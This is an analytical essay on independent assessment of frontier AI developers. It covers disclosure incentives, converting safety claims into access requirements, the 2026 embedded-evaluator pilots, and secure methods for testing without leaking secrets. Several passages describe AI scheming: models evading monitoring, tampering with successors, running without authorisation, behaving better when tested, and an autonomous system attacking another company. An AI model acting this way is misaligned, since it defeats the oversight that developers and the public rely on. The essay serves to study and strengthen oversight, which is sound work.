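| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
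| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **Average of these six** | **36** | **54** | **43** |

The fall is partly due to stricter scoring. The team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the others harder to satisfy. But some companies also disclosed less. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much computation it used for training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

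The industry has plainly not unraveled into full disclosure, and what companies choose to publish fits the exceptions rather well. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, which help sell their models. Only four published results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, which would be a disclosure cost that falls mainly on bad news.

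Only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount of computation behind their models. Google explained that such figures, combined with others, could help competitors work out its methods. Dye's explanation cannot apply here, because everyone knows that developers have the number. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI wants to be "extremely transparent" and Dario Amodei has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, criticises their companies for withholding the figure and argues that both could publish it right away. So either the figure is a valuable secret or customers do not penalise its absence enough to matter.

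None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. A large overlap would make a good score nearly meaningless. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company measured the overlap and disliked the result or never measured it. When no competitor publishes the figure either, no single company looks bad for omitting it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The spread from 14 to 95 partly supports this, since IBM has shown that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM may also have less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is small by the standards of the largest developers, and the developers whose models probably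 used the most computation say the least about it. Differences in what companies stand to lose could produce much of the same spread even if their attitudes to transparency were the same.

The type of customer also seems to affect disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Business buyers take on some of the model's risks and have staff to read the documents, so they are closer to the sceptical audience that unraveling requires. However, four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

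The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all rank in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. This suggests that a leading developer will disclose capability results and usage policies with little negotiation. It probably won't volunteer risk results, training computation or test contamination, so a contract would need to require them.

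### Terms that make silence informative

The easiest improvement is to make clear who has tested. An assessor can announce each assessment when it begins, naming the developer and the subject, before either side knows the result. This reveals no technical secrets. Under Dye's formula, if the share of untested developers falls from 25% to 1% and the public knows it, the share of tested developers that hide their results falls from 33% to 9%. Redactions should also be disclosed, because readers can discount for them only if they know that something is missing.

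METR did the opposite in its Frontier Risk Report by letting companies withdraw silently. It may have needed to, since a developer that cannot leave quietly has more to lose by joining. A reasonable compromise is to let developers withdraw privately until a fixed date before testing starts, then publish the list of participants. The timetable should also be set in advance, for instance one assessment for every major release. Otherwise developers can respond to publicity about tests by having fewer of them, as Matthews and Postlewaite would predict.

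Results also have to be comparable, because customers cannot hold a developer's silence against it if the other developers have all answered different questions. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends more consistent disclosure and says companies should first decide who will use the information and for what decision. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations of this kind. A shared set of questions, with a visible blank wherever a developer declines to answer, would serve most readers better than a long report in each company's own format.

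The value of a common grade depends on how well assessors award it. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems in how grading worked. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, these included grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Assessors of AI models would face the same difficulty with less settled methods. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, so two assessors could give the same model very different results without either making a mistake. Comparable results therefore require common scoring rules and some check that assessors apply them consistently.

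In the simple model, the silent share is 2*c*, so each one-point cut in the cost of disclosure lowers it by two percentage points. Cutting *c* from 15 to 5 reduces it from 30% to 10%. Part of that cost is paperwork. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies a template with sample answers, and the companies' answers became more standardised. Asking a precise question can also show that a secret was less sensitive than companies had assumed. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, although an earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on their promises in this area. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, even though both had cited security as a reason for silence elsewhere.

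The competitive harm from disclosing real secrets is harder to reduce. Google objected largely to publishing several figures together, since a competitor can learn more from computation, model size and architecture combined than from any one of them. A developer asked for all three may disclose none, and is more likely to answer if the interface covers only the figure most relevant to risk.

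## Choosing the minimum requirements

To request only the information most relevant to risk, a drafter has to know what question it will be used to answer. The simplest way to define that question is to write the safety claim as a statement that could turn out to be false. The drafter then lists the evidence that would refute the claim and requests only the access an assessor needs to look for that evidence.

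Developers and assessors already think in terms of claims. OpenAI defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence for them, and the Frontier Model Forum wants "fit-for-purpose" assessments with much the same aim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. In July 2026, when METR considered how outsiders could investigate AI agents that had acted against human intent, it similarly started with the questions an investigation should answer, then set out the access this might require. The disagreement is mostly about who chooses the claims and who decides what the evidence requires.

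### From a claim to a list of access

A usable claim names a system, a behaviour and the conditions under which the claim holds. "Our model is safe" names only the first, so no particular finding would refute it. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, makes two better claims:

- With its safeguards on, the released model writes working attack code in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, using an agreed list of methods.
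- No model tried to evade Larkfield's monitoring while staff were using it inside the company during the past three months.

| | Attack-code claim | Monitoring claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that would refute it | Working attack code at or above the stated rate | A single attempt, found in a transcript, an alert or a staff member's account |
| Access to request | Several thousand queries to the model as customers will receive it | Search of all internal transcripts, a list of every internal system that runs a model, alerts and incident records, interviews with the staff who handle them |
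| Access to leave out | Internal documents, training data, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) | Training data, weights, the model's size and design |

The assessor needs only black-box access to test the attack-code claim. If the model succeeded once in a thousand attempts on average, 3,000 attempts would produce no success only about 5% of the time. An assessor who sees 3,000 failures can therefore accept the claim with 95% confidence, so the contract should allow at least that many queries. The assessor can also repeat some of the tests on the released product to check that Larkfield is selling the model it submitted.

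This result covers only the methods on the list, and an attacker may find one that isn't on it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover everything a user might type, so the results depend on the assessor's technique.

A small change in a claim's wording can also change the access an assessor needs. If Larkfield claimed that its model *cannot* write attack code, tests on the finished product would not be enough, because the safeguards may hide what the model can do. The assessor would need a version without those safeguards and perhaps the ability to retrain it.

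Checking the monitoring claim requires internal records, and a sample of them is not enough. If 5 of a million transcripts contain an attempt to evade monitoring, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of including at least one of the five. The assessor therefore has to search all the transcripts, although the search can run on Larkfield's own machines. A weaker claim would be easier to check. If Larkfield claimed only that fewer than one transcript in a thousand contained an attempt, a random sample of 3,000 would be enough, provided the assessor could recognise an attempt on reading it.

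For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used three forms of non-public evidence: existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing materials are especially useful for refuting a claim, because staff wrote them for purposes other than the review. Written answers are easier to slant, but the assessor can follow up on evasive answers in interviews.

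The drafter should then compare the two lists and drop any item of access that could not reveal refuting evidence. If there is refuting evidence that no item would reveal, the assessor needs more access or Larkfield needs to make a narrower claim. Without interviews, for example, the assessor could report that it found no attempt in the transcripts and alerts, but it might miss one that a staff member saw and never recorded.

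The procedure tests only the claims somebody wrote down, so a developer that chooses those claims by itself can submit its best-behaved system for testing. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, one of several ways an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer may also change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public product well while leaving its training systems exposed. An assessor therefore needs a say in choosing the claims and a list of the models the developer is running, even if it will examine only one of them.

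### AEF-1 and the five conditions

Several groups have proposed minimum terms that a drafter could adopt. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of assessors that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page lists it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

AEF-1's access clause, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This summarizes the claim-to-evidence procedure and works for any kind of assessment, but it leaves the parties to argue about what is sufficient. AEF-1 also includes an employment check on assessors and requires them to disclose ownership by a developer's competitors, although Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its conflict rules have serious loopholes.

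In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded assessors, the Forum published an open letter with more demanding terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five:

1. Assessors are independent. Developers do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, no payment depends on the findings, and the assessor keeps editorial control.
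2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of its own staff.
3. Assessors can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Any redaction process has a time limit and covers only a few protected interests.
4. Developers do not retaliate against assessors for unflattering findings, and assessors have funding that will survive such findings.
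5. Assessors get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The fifth condition gives a drafter a benchmark that both sides can observe, which AEF-1 does not. If an internal risk assessor can open a file and the outside one cannot, the developer has to explain the difference. The condition also limits this access to "the purposes of their evaluations", so it does not entitle assessors to everything the developer has. The letter's signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also the heads of organisations that would embed the assessors. Those organisations have an interest in generous access, as developers do in restricting it.

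### Apollo's four claims

Apollo presents its principles as a minimal starting point and limits them to loss of control through scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers. It warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims to continue safely. These are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that somebody would notice if it reasoned about subversion.

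Each claim requires different evidence. An assessor would need training records to check the claim about rewards, logs of real use for the claim about internal deployment, and access to models for the claim about tests. For the claim about detection, the assessor would look for subversive reasoning that the developer's monitors had missed. Only the claim about tests could plausibly be checked with black-box access alone, and then only if the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

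### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues rank how much model access, information, and time an assessor receives, but only for tests of dangerous capabilities. They combine access and information into three levels and treat time separately. They match the levels to phrases in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign. The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate".

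| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the topics excluded from training data | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a partial view of the model's internal workings, and retraining on the assessor's own data | Substantial, such as the share of training data with dangerous uses | A significant jump in capability |
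| AL3 | White-box: full access to the internal workings and more flexible retraining | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

They report that the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside assessors of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had one week. With three weeks or less, assessors usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Larkfield is six weeks from release, so 20 business days would leave it two weeks for repairs without delaying the release. But a developer may still be changing the model during those 20 days, so the assessor may end up testing a version that nobody will use.

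The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues rank how much a reader can trust an assessment's conclusion. This depends on the assessment's duration and methods and the assessor's independence, as well as access. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Any intentional concealment, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
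| AAL-2 | Months at least | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

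At AAL-1, assessors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff about what happens in practice, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The two schemes use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw scores for each possible next word as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them in AAL-1, which they call black-box. Both count the model's chain of thought and versions without safeguards as black-box, though a stricter definition would exclude them. "Black-box access" in a contract could therefore mean several things, so it is safer to list the specific kinds of access.

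### Where the proposals agree and differ

In all five proposals, the purpose of an assessment determines at least some of the access the assessor gets. None treats a sound test of one model as proof that a company is safe. They differ mainly in what they set a minimum for. AEF-1 and the five conditions cover the relationship between developer and assessor, Apollo covers the claims, Charnock and colleagues cover what the assessor receives, and Brundage and colleagues cover the confidence that results. A contract can take its claims from Apollo, its list of items from Charnock and colleagues and its conduct rules from the Forum, then use the AALs to state how much confidence the result supports.

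They do conflict over how much access an assessor should start with. Under the fifth condition, an embedded assessor starts with the same access as an internal risk assessor, and the developer must justify any exceptions. Under the access levels, a developer releasing a minor update could reasonably offer very little. The choice matters most when something unexpected turns up, because an assessor with employee-equivalent access can follow a lead immediately, while one with a fixed list has to request more access first.

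### What the agreements of 2026 grant

Anthropic and OpenAI made the best-documented agreements. METR's team of six can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The sources for the terms of OpenAI's pilots are Apollo Research, Transluce and OpenAI's own text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Dashes in the comparison mark missing information.

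| Agreement | Duration | Models and records seen | Staff approval | Payment | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Ongoing from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | — | None, under METR's general policy | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems | OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | OpenAI's dispute process |
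| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | None, under METR's general policy | OpenAI's dispute process |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
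| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | The internal workings of models | — | — | OpenAI's dispute process |

Anthropic's agreement nearly meets the fifth condition, since both use the company's internal risk assessors as the benchmark. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so it partly meets the second condition. METR's October study, which took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, resembled AAL-2 more than AAL-1. AAL-3 would add white-box access to every model and years of continuous monitoring, which is more than six people could easily cover.

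Transluce has said that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The six-week timetable matches AAL-1, although the transcripts and safety documents go beyond what AAL-1 requires. Goodfire examines the models most deeply, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but METR sets its own priorities within that run and decides what to search for. This is a sensible way to scope an assessment because the developer limits what the assessor examines without directing the search.

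Together, the four pilots cover more of OpenAI than any one of them does, but the assessors in each pilot could reach a sound conclusion about their own part without anyone examining how the parts fit together. The second condition would help if OpenAI let the assessors compare findings.

### Apollo's pilot narrows

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo was to examine, in two stages, claims almost identical to its own four. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded assessment. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety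 group, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

If Meinke's description is right, the pilot can still refute the claim about training by finding one training step that rewards subversion, but it cannot confirm the claim, because the rest of the training might contain such a step. It would also provide little evidence about internal use. Six people for four months is about 104 person-weeks, almost four times what METR spent on its October study at Anthropic, so evaluators can have a lot of time without having broad access.

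Narrow access also weakens the incentive to be honest. In the earlier invented example, the developer benefits from admitting a weak safeguard only if the assessor's chance of missing it is at most 60%. Suppose a training process has ten parts, each equally likely to contain the weakness, and the assessor finds any weakness in the parts it sees. An assessor who sees one part at random misses the weakness 90% of the time, so the developer does better by hiding it. For honesty to be the better choice, the assessor would have to see at least four parts. If the developer picks the parts, it can leave out the weak one, so even nine would not be enough.

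OpenAI sees its programme differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". In a statement to NPR before Apollo's December complaint, the company said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. No standard binds OpenAI, but AEF-1 was almost a year old by then and the five conditions had been public for two months, so the company had proposals to work from.

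### How early and how deep

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) begins its case for deeper access with the weakness of testing a finished model. It says that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked that company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also gives three general reasons why such tests fall short. First, a company may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could start running without authorisation or tamper with its successor during that time. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

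The arguments about internal use and procedures are convincing. Larkfield's monitoring claim is an example of both, and no test of the finished model could settle it. Amodei also accepts the point, since the pledge, as Gyges quotes it, has assessors examine training pipelines and processes as well as completed models. These arguments support access to earlier checkpoints and internal records, but they do not show that an assessor needs everything an employee can see. Access to earlier checkpoints may not solve the problem of models recognising tests, because a model might recognise a test at an early checkpoint too. For that problem, assessors would need records of real use or a view of the model's internal workings.

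Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. METR had unusually good access for its October study of Anthropic, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so more files would not necessarily have helped. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

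Developers can also reasonably limit access because of concerns about leaks and staff time. OpenAI says it grants access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is the principle behind the claim-to-evidence procedure. The problem is that OpenAI also decides what each evaluation needs, as it does under Transluce's terms.

The developers are right that the claim should determine how much access evaluators get, and Apollo is right that many important claims require evidence from before release. The dispute over Apollo's pilot comes from reducing access while keeping a broad set of claims that depend on it. OpenAI could resolve it by restoring the access or by narrowing the claims to those the remaining access can support.

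### What a drafter can drop

Evaluators don't need white-box access when the claim concerns only how the finished product behaves. They need training data and computing records only if the claim is about training. Full employee-like access is a convenient benchmark for an open-ended investigation, but it isn't necessary when a contract names two or three precise claims.

Internal messaging is a harder case. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could see the company's Slack. Messages would be valuable to assessors testing a claim that nobody had raised concerns, or that staff follow a policy in practice. For most other claims, they would mainly expose secrets and private conversations. Brundage and colleagues include continuous access to safety-related messages only at AAL-3, so a near-term contract can leave out this access if it has strong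 interview terms.

Interviews should remain a minimum requirement wherever the claim is about what people do. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and they cannot do that if the developer selects all of them. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to others, but an employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the request. A better term would let the assessor choose interviewees from the organisation chart and speak to them without a manager present.

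The assessor must also choose its own samples, for the reason shown in the ten-part example, and must be able to confirm that the system it tested is the one in use. A week may be enough time to rerun existing tests, but 20 business days is a sensible minimum for a new model or a new kind of test.

A developer can reasonably screen embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as OpenAI does at Transluce. But if the grounds for rejection aren't stated, the developer can use screening to exclude the most effective investigators. The contract should list the permitted grounds and require the developer to give its reason for each rejection.

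An assessor that finds something unexpected needs a way to ask for more access, and someone outside the team being assessed has to settle disputes. Transluce has the clearest route. It can take concerns from its contact to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee if that fails. Each step needs a deadline, because a two-week dispute would use up a third of a six-week pilot. Three working days per step would be reasonable.

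Finally, refusing access should have a consequence. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI assessors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The assessor must therefore be free, as Transluce is, to say what it asked for and did not get. If Larkfield withheld a month of transcripts without a good reason, the assessor would report the monitoring claim as unsupported, and Larkfield would have to weigh that finding against whatever the transcripts contain.

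## Letting assessors test without leaking secrets

Larkfield might have a good reason to withhold a month of transcripts, such as customer data that its staff pasted into them. An assessor can often get its answer from the transcripts without reading them. Other methods protect the model's weights or keep the assessor's test questions from the developer. These methods differ a lot in price and in what they hide, so a drafter needs to know which secret is at risk before choosing a method.

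### What can leak, and to whom

| Secret | Who should not get it | What a leak would do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rivals, criminals, foreign governments | Give them a working copy, which they could strip of its safeguards |
| Training methods and model design | Rivals | Save them the cost of the research |
| Computing figures | Rivals | Help them work out the training methods |
| Customer data | Almost everyone, including most assessors | Breach privacy law and lose customers' trust |
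| Hazardous findings, such as ways past a safeguard | Malicious users | Help them cause harm |
| The assessor's test questions and scoring methods | The developer | Make later scores unreliable |

Most work on secure access concerns the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that assessors need protection too. Their definition of the problem compares what each side wants to hide with what the other side needs:

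- *H*d is what the developer wants to hide, and *N*d is what it needs from the assessor.
- *H*a is what the assessor wants to hide, and *N*a is what it needs from the developer.

The developer and the assessor have a mutual privacy problem when each needs something the other wants to keep private. For example, the assessor may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer, Larkfield, wants to keep locked up. Larkfield may want to read the test questions to check that they are fair, while the assessor wants to keep them private.

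One way to avoid leaks is to reduce what each side needs to know. An assessor has to know which version of a model it tested, but a detailed description of that version could reveal how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID instead, which identifies the version without revealing anything else about it.

### Why leaked questions ruin later tests

Suppose a model can solve 40% of questions it hasn't seen, but has memorised the answers to the 30% of test questions that leaked into its training data. It will score 58%, because it gets all of the leaked questions right and 40% of the rest. The assessor cannot tell that 18 percentage points of that score came from memory.

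If questions from a test of dangerous behaviour leak, the developer could train its model to refuse them. The model would then look safer than it is, since it may still answer similar questions that were not in the test. When an assessor uses the same questions for several developers, a leak to one also makes the comparison unfair to the others.

Assessors already hold back their best questions to avoid exposing them to developers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, rather than the fully private one, because the questions had to pass through a system that OpenAI operated. Test questions can also be dangerous in themselves, for instance if they describe how to attack a computer network.

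### Contracts and staff screening

The cheapest protection is a confidentiality agreement with the assessor. Developers often add checks on the people involved. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off" periods, which in other industries usually restrict how soon someone can join a rival.

A threat to sue works only if the assessor could pay. In the earlier example, a leak from the on-site review would cost Larkfield $400 million. If the assessor is a nonprofit with $20 million in the bank, Larkfield could recover at most a twentieth of its loss, and only if it could prove where the leak came from. A contract also doesn't prevent theft or accidental leaks.

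Contracts protect the assessor even less. A developer can promise not to store the test questions, but an assessor that sends them through the developer's API usually can't check whether the developer stores them.

### Developer-owned devices and on-site rooms

Under stricter terms, assessors work in the developer's offices and on its devices, as Transluce's staff are to do at OpenAI. The developer can then block copying, record which files people open, and end access when the work is finished. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site work the preferred format for deep evaluations but considered it infeasible at the time. OpenAI's pilots suggest it has become feasible for small teams.

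This protects large secrets much better than small ones. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, but an expert who reads a one-paragraph description of a training trick will remember it after handing back the laptop. For training methods, the number of people who read the documents therefore matters more than where they read them.

This protection reduces the assessor's own privacy. The developer can see anything the assessor types on the developer's device, including test questions and search terms, and the search terms reveal what the assessor suspects. A sensible contract lets assessors keep their plans and draft findings on their own machines, so that they can bring in only the tests they are willing to let the developer see.

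### Remote queries that return only approved results

An assessor sometimes needs an answer from confidential records but has no need to read them. Tlaie and Farrell describe a similar arrangement for models, "de facto white-box" access, in which an assessor can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. For records, the procedure would go like this:

1. Larkfield gives the assessor fake transcripts in the same format as the real ones.
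2. The assessor writes a search program and tries it out on the fake transcripts.
3. Larkfield's staff read the program and check that it will output only what both sides agreed, such as a count.
4. Larkfield runs the program on the real transcripts, on its own machines.
5. Larkfield checks the result and releases it.

The nonprofit OpenMined has built software for this kind of work. Outside researchers have used it to study social media recommendation algorithms for the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. OpenMined has also run a trial with UK AISI on evaluating advanced models. Such trials can show that the method works between willing partners, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work with a developer that has something to hide.

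Such a developer could cheat by running the program on an incomplete set of records. Tang (2026) complains in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm that a transcript is complete. As a partial remedy, the developer could publish a fingerprint of its records every day, before it knows what an assessor will ask for. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents from it. Daily fingerprints would stop Larkfield from deleting an awkward transcript later, but not from leaving it out of that day's fingerprinted records.

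Approved results can also leak more than they seem to. If one query counts the suspicious transcripts among 1,000 and another counts them among 999 of the same transcripts, the difference reveals whether the missing one was suspicious. A common defence is differential privacy, which adds small random errors to each result so that no single record noticeably affects it. But a single transcript would refute Larkfield's monitoring claim, so differential privacy would hide the fact the assessor needs. For this claim, it is better to release exact counts and limit the number of queries.

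Remote queries work poorly for open-ended searches. Bucknall and colleagues note that an assessor who can only ask whether a dataset contains a particular item might find a copyright violation but would struggle to find all the harmful content. The developer also reads every program before running it, so it can see the assessor's methods.

### Secure hardware

Some recent processors can keep data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Anyone who sends data to such a chip needs to know what program will use it, which they can check through remote attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The sender sends the data only if the fingerprint matches that of the agreed program. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a practical way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on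 AI chips.

The slowdown is small. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use. The chip lost 2.9% of its throughput when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% when handling one at a time. A test that normally takes ten hours would take about 18 minutes longer in the first case and almost two hours longer in the second. Assessors can usually send their questions in large batches, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

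In 2025, researchers at Cambridge built a prototype of such a test, called Attestable Audits, and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype showed that the idea is feasible, but anyone can download Llama's weights, so nobody had to trust the hardware with a valuable secret.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that this includes trusting the manufacturer's keys, the chip's internal software and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are clues such as timing that can reveal what a chip is processing. The method also works only on certain chips, which Song says do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that runs its model on those would have to move it to different hardware for the test, so the assessor would be testing a slightly different system.

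### A private test on private weights

Suppose an assessor has 3,000 private questions for testing Larkfield's claim that its model writes working attack code in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Larkfield will not hand over the model's weights, and the assessor will not hand over the questions. With secure hardware, they can still run the test as follows.

| Step | What Larkfield learns | What the assessor learns |
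|---|---|---|
| Both inspect a program that will run the test and output only the number of successful attacks | How the test is scored | How the program runs the model |
| Larkfield publishes a fingerprint of its weights, and the assessor one of its questions | Nothing about the questions | Nothing about the weights |
| The chip attests which program it is running | That it is the agreed program | The same |
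| Each side encrypts its file and sends it, and the program checks both files against the fingerprints | The approximate size of the test | The approximate size of the model |
| The program runs the test | How long it took | The same |
| The program signs the score together with both fingerprints, then deletes the files | The score | The score |

The fingerprints prevent either side from changing its file after the agreement. The public can see the signed score and both fingerprints, but not the weights or the questions.

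Even if the assessor had hidden malicious code in the test program, the score could leak almost nothing about the model's weights. A whole number from 0 to 3,000 carries less than 12 bits of information, while a model with 400 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The number of runs also has to be limited, since each one releases another score.

Under this arrangement, the program has to include instructions for running the model, which reveal the model's design. Larkfield could supply that part as a sealed component, but the assessor would then have to trust that it handles test questions the same way as any others. The program also has to score the answers automatically, since a human expert who read them would break the seal.

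Keeping the questions secret also makes repairs harder. If the model wrote working attack code nine times when the claimed limit was three, Larkfield would know that it had a problem but not what to fix. The assessor could reveal a few of the questions that produced working code and never use them again. Without an agreement like this, Larkfield loses much of the value of finding flaws early.

### Cryptographic proofs

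A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a fingerprint. It then runs the model on a question and does a lot of extra computation to produce a proof. Anyone with the commitment, question, answer and proof can check that the committed model produced the answer, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

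These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) still reported that they took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a much faster system that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

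Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Song gives figures for several other systems, including ZKML and zkLLM, which prove a whole computation, and SLP, which proves a sample of it. The tests used different hardware and amounts of text, so the times are only roughly comparable.

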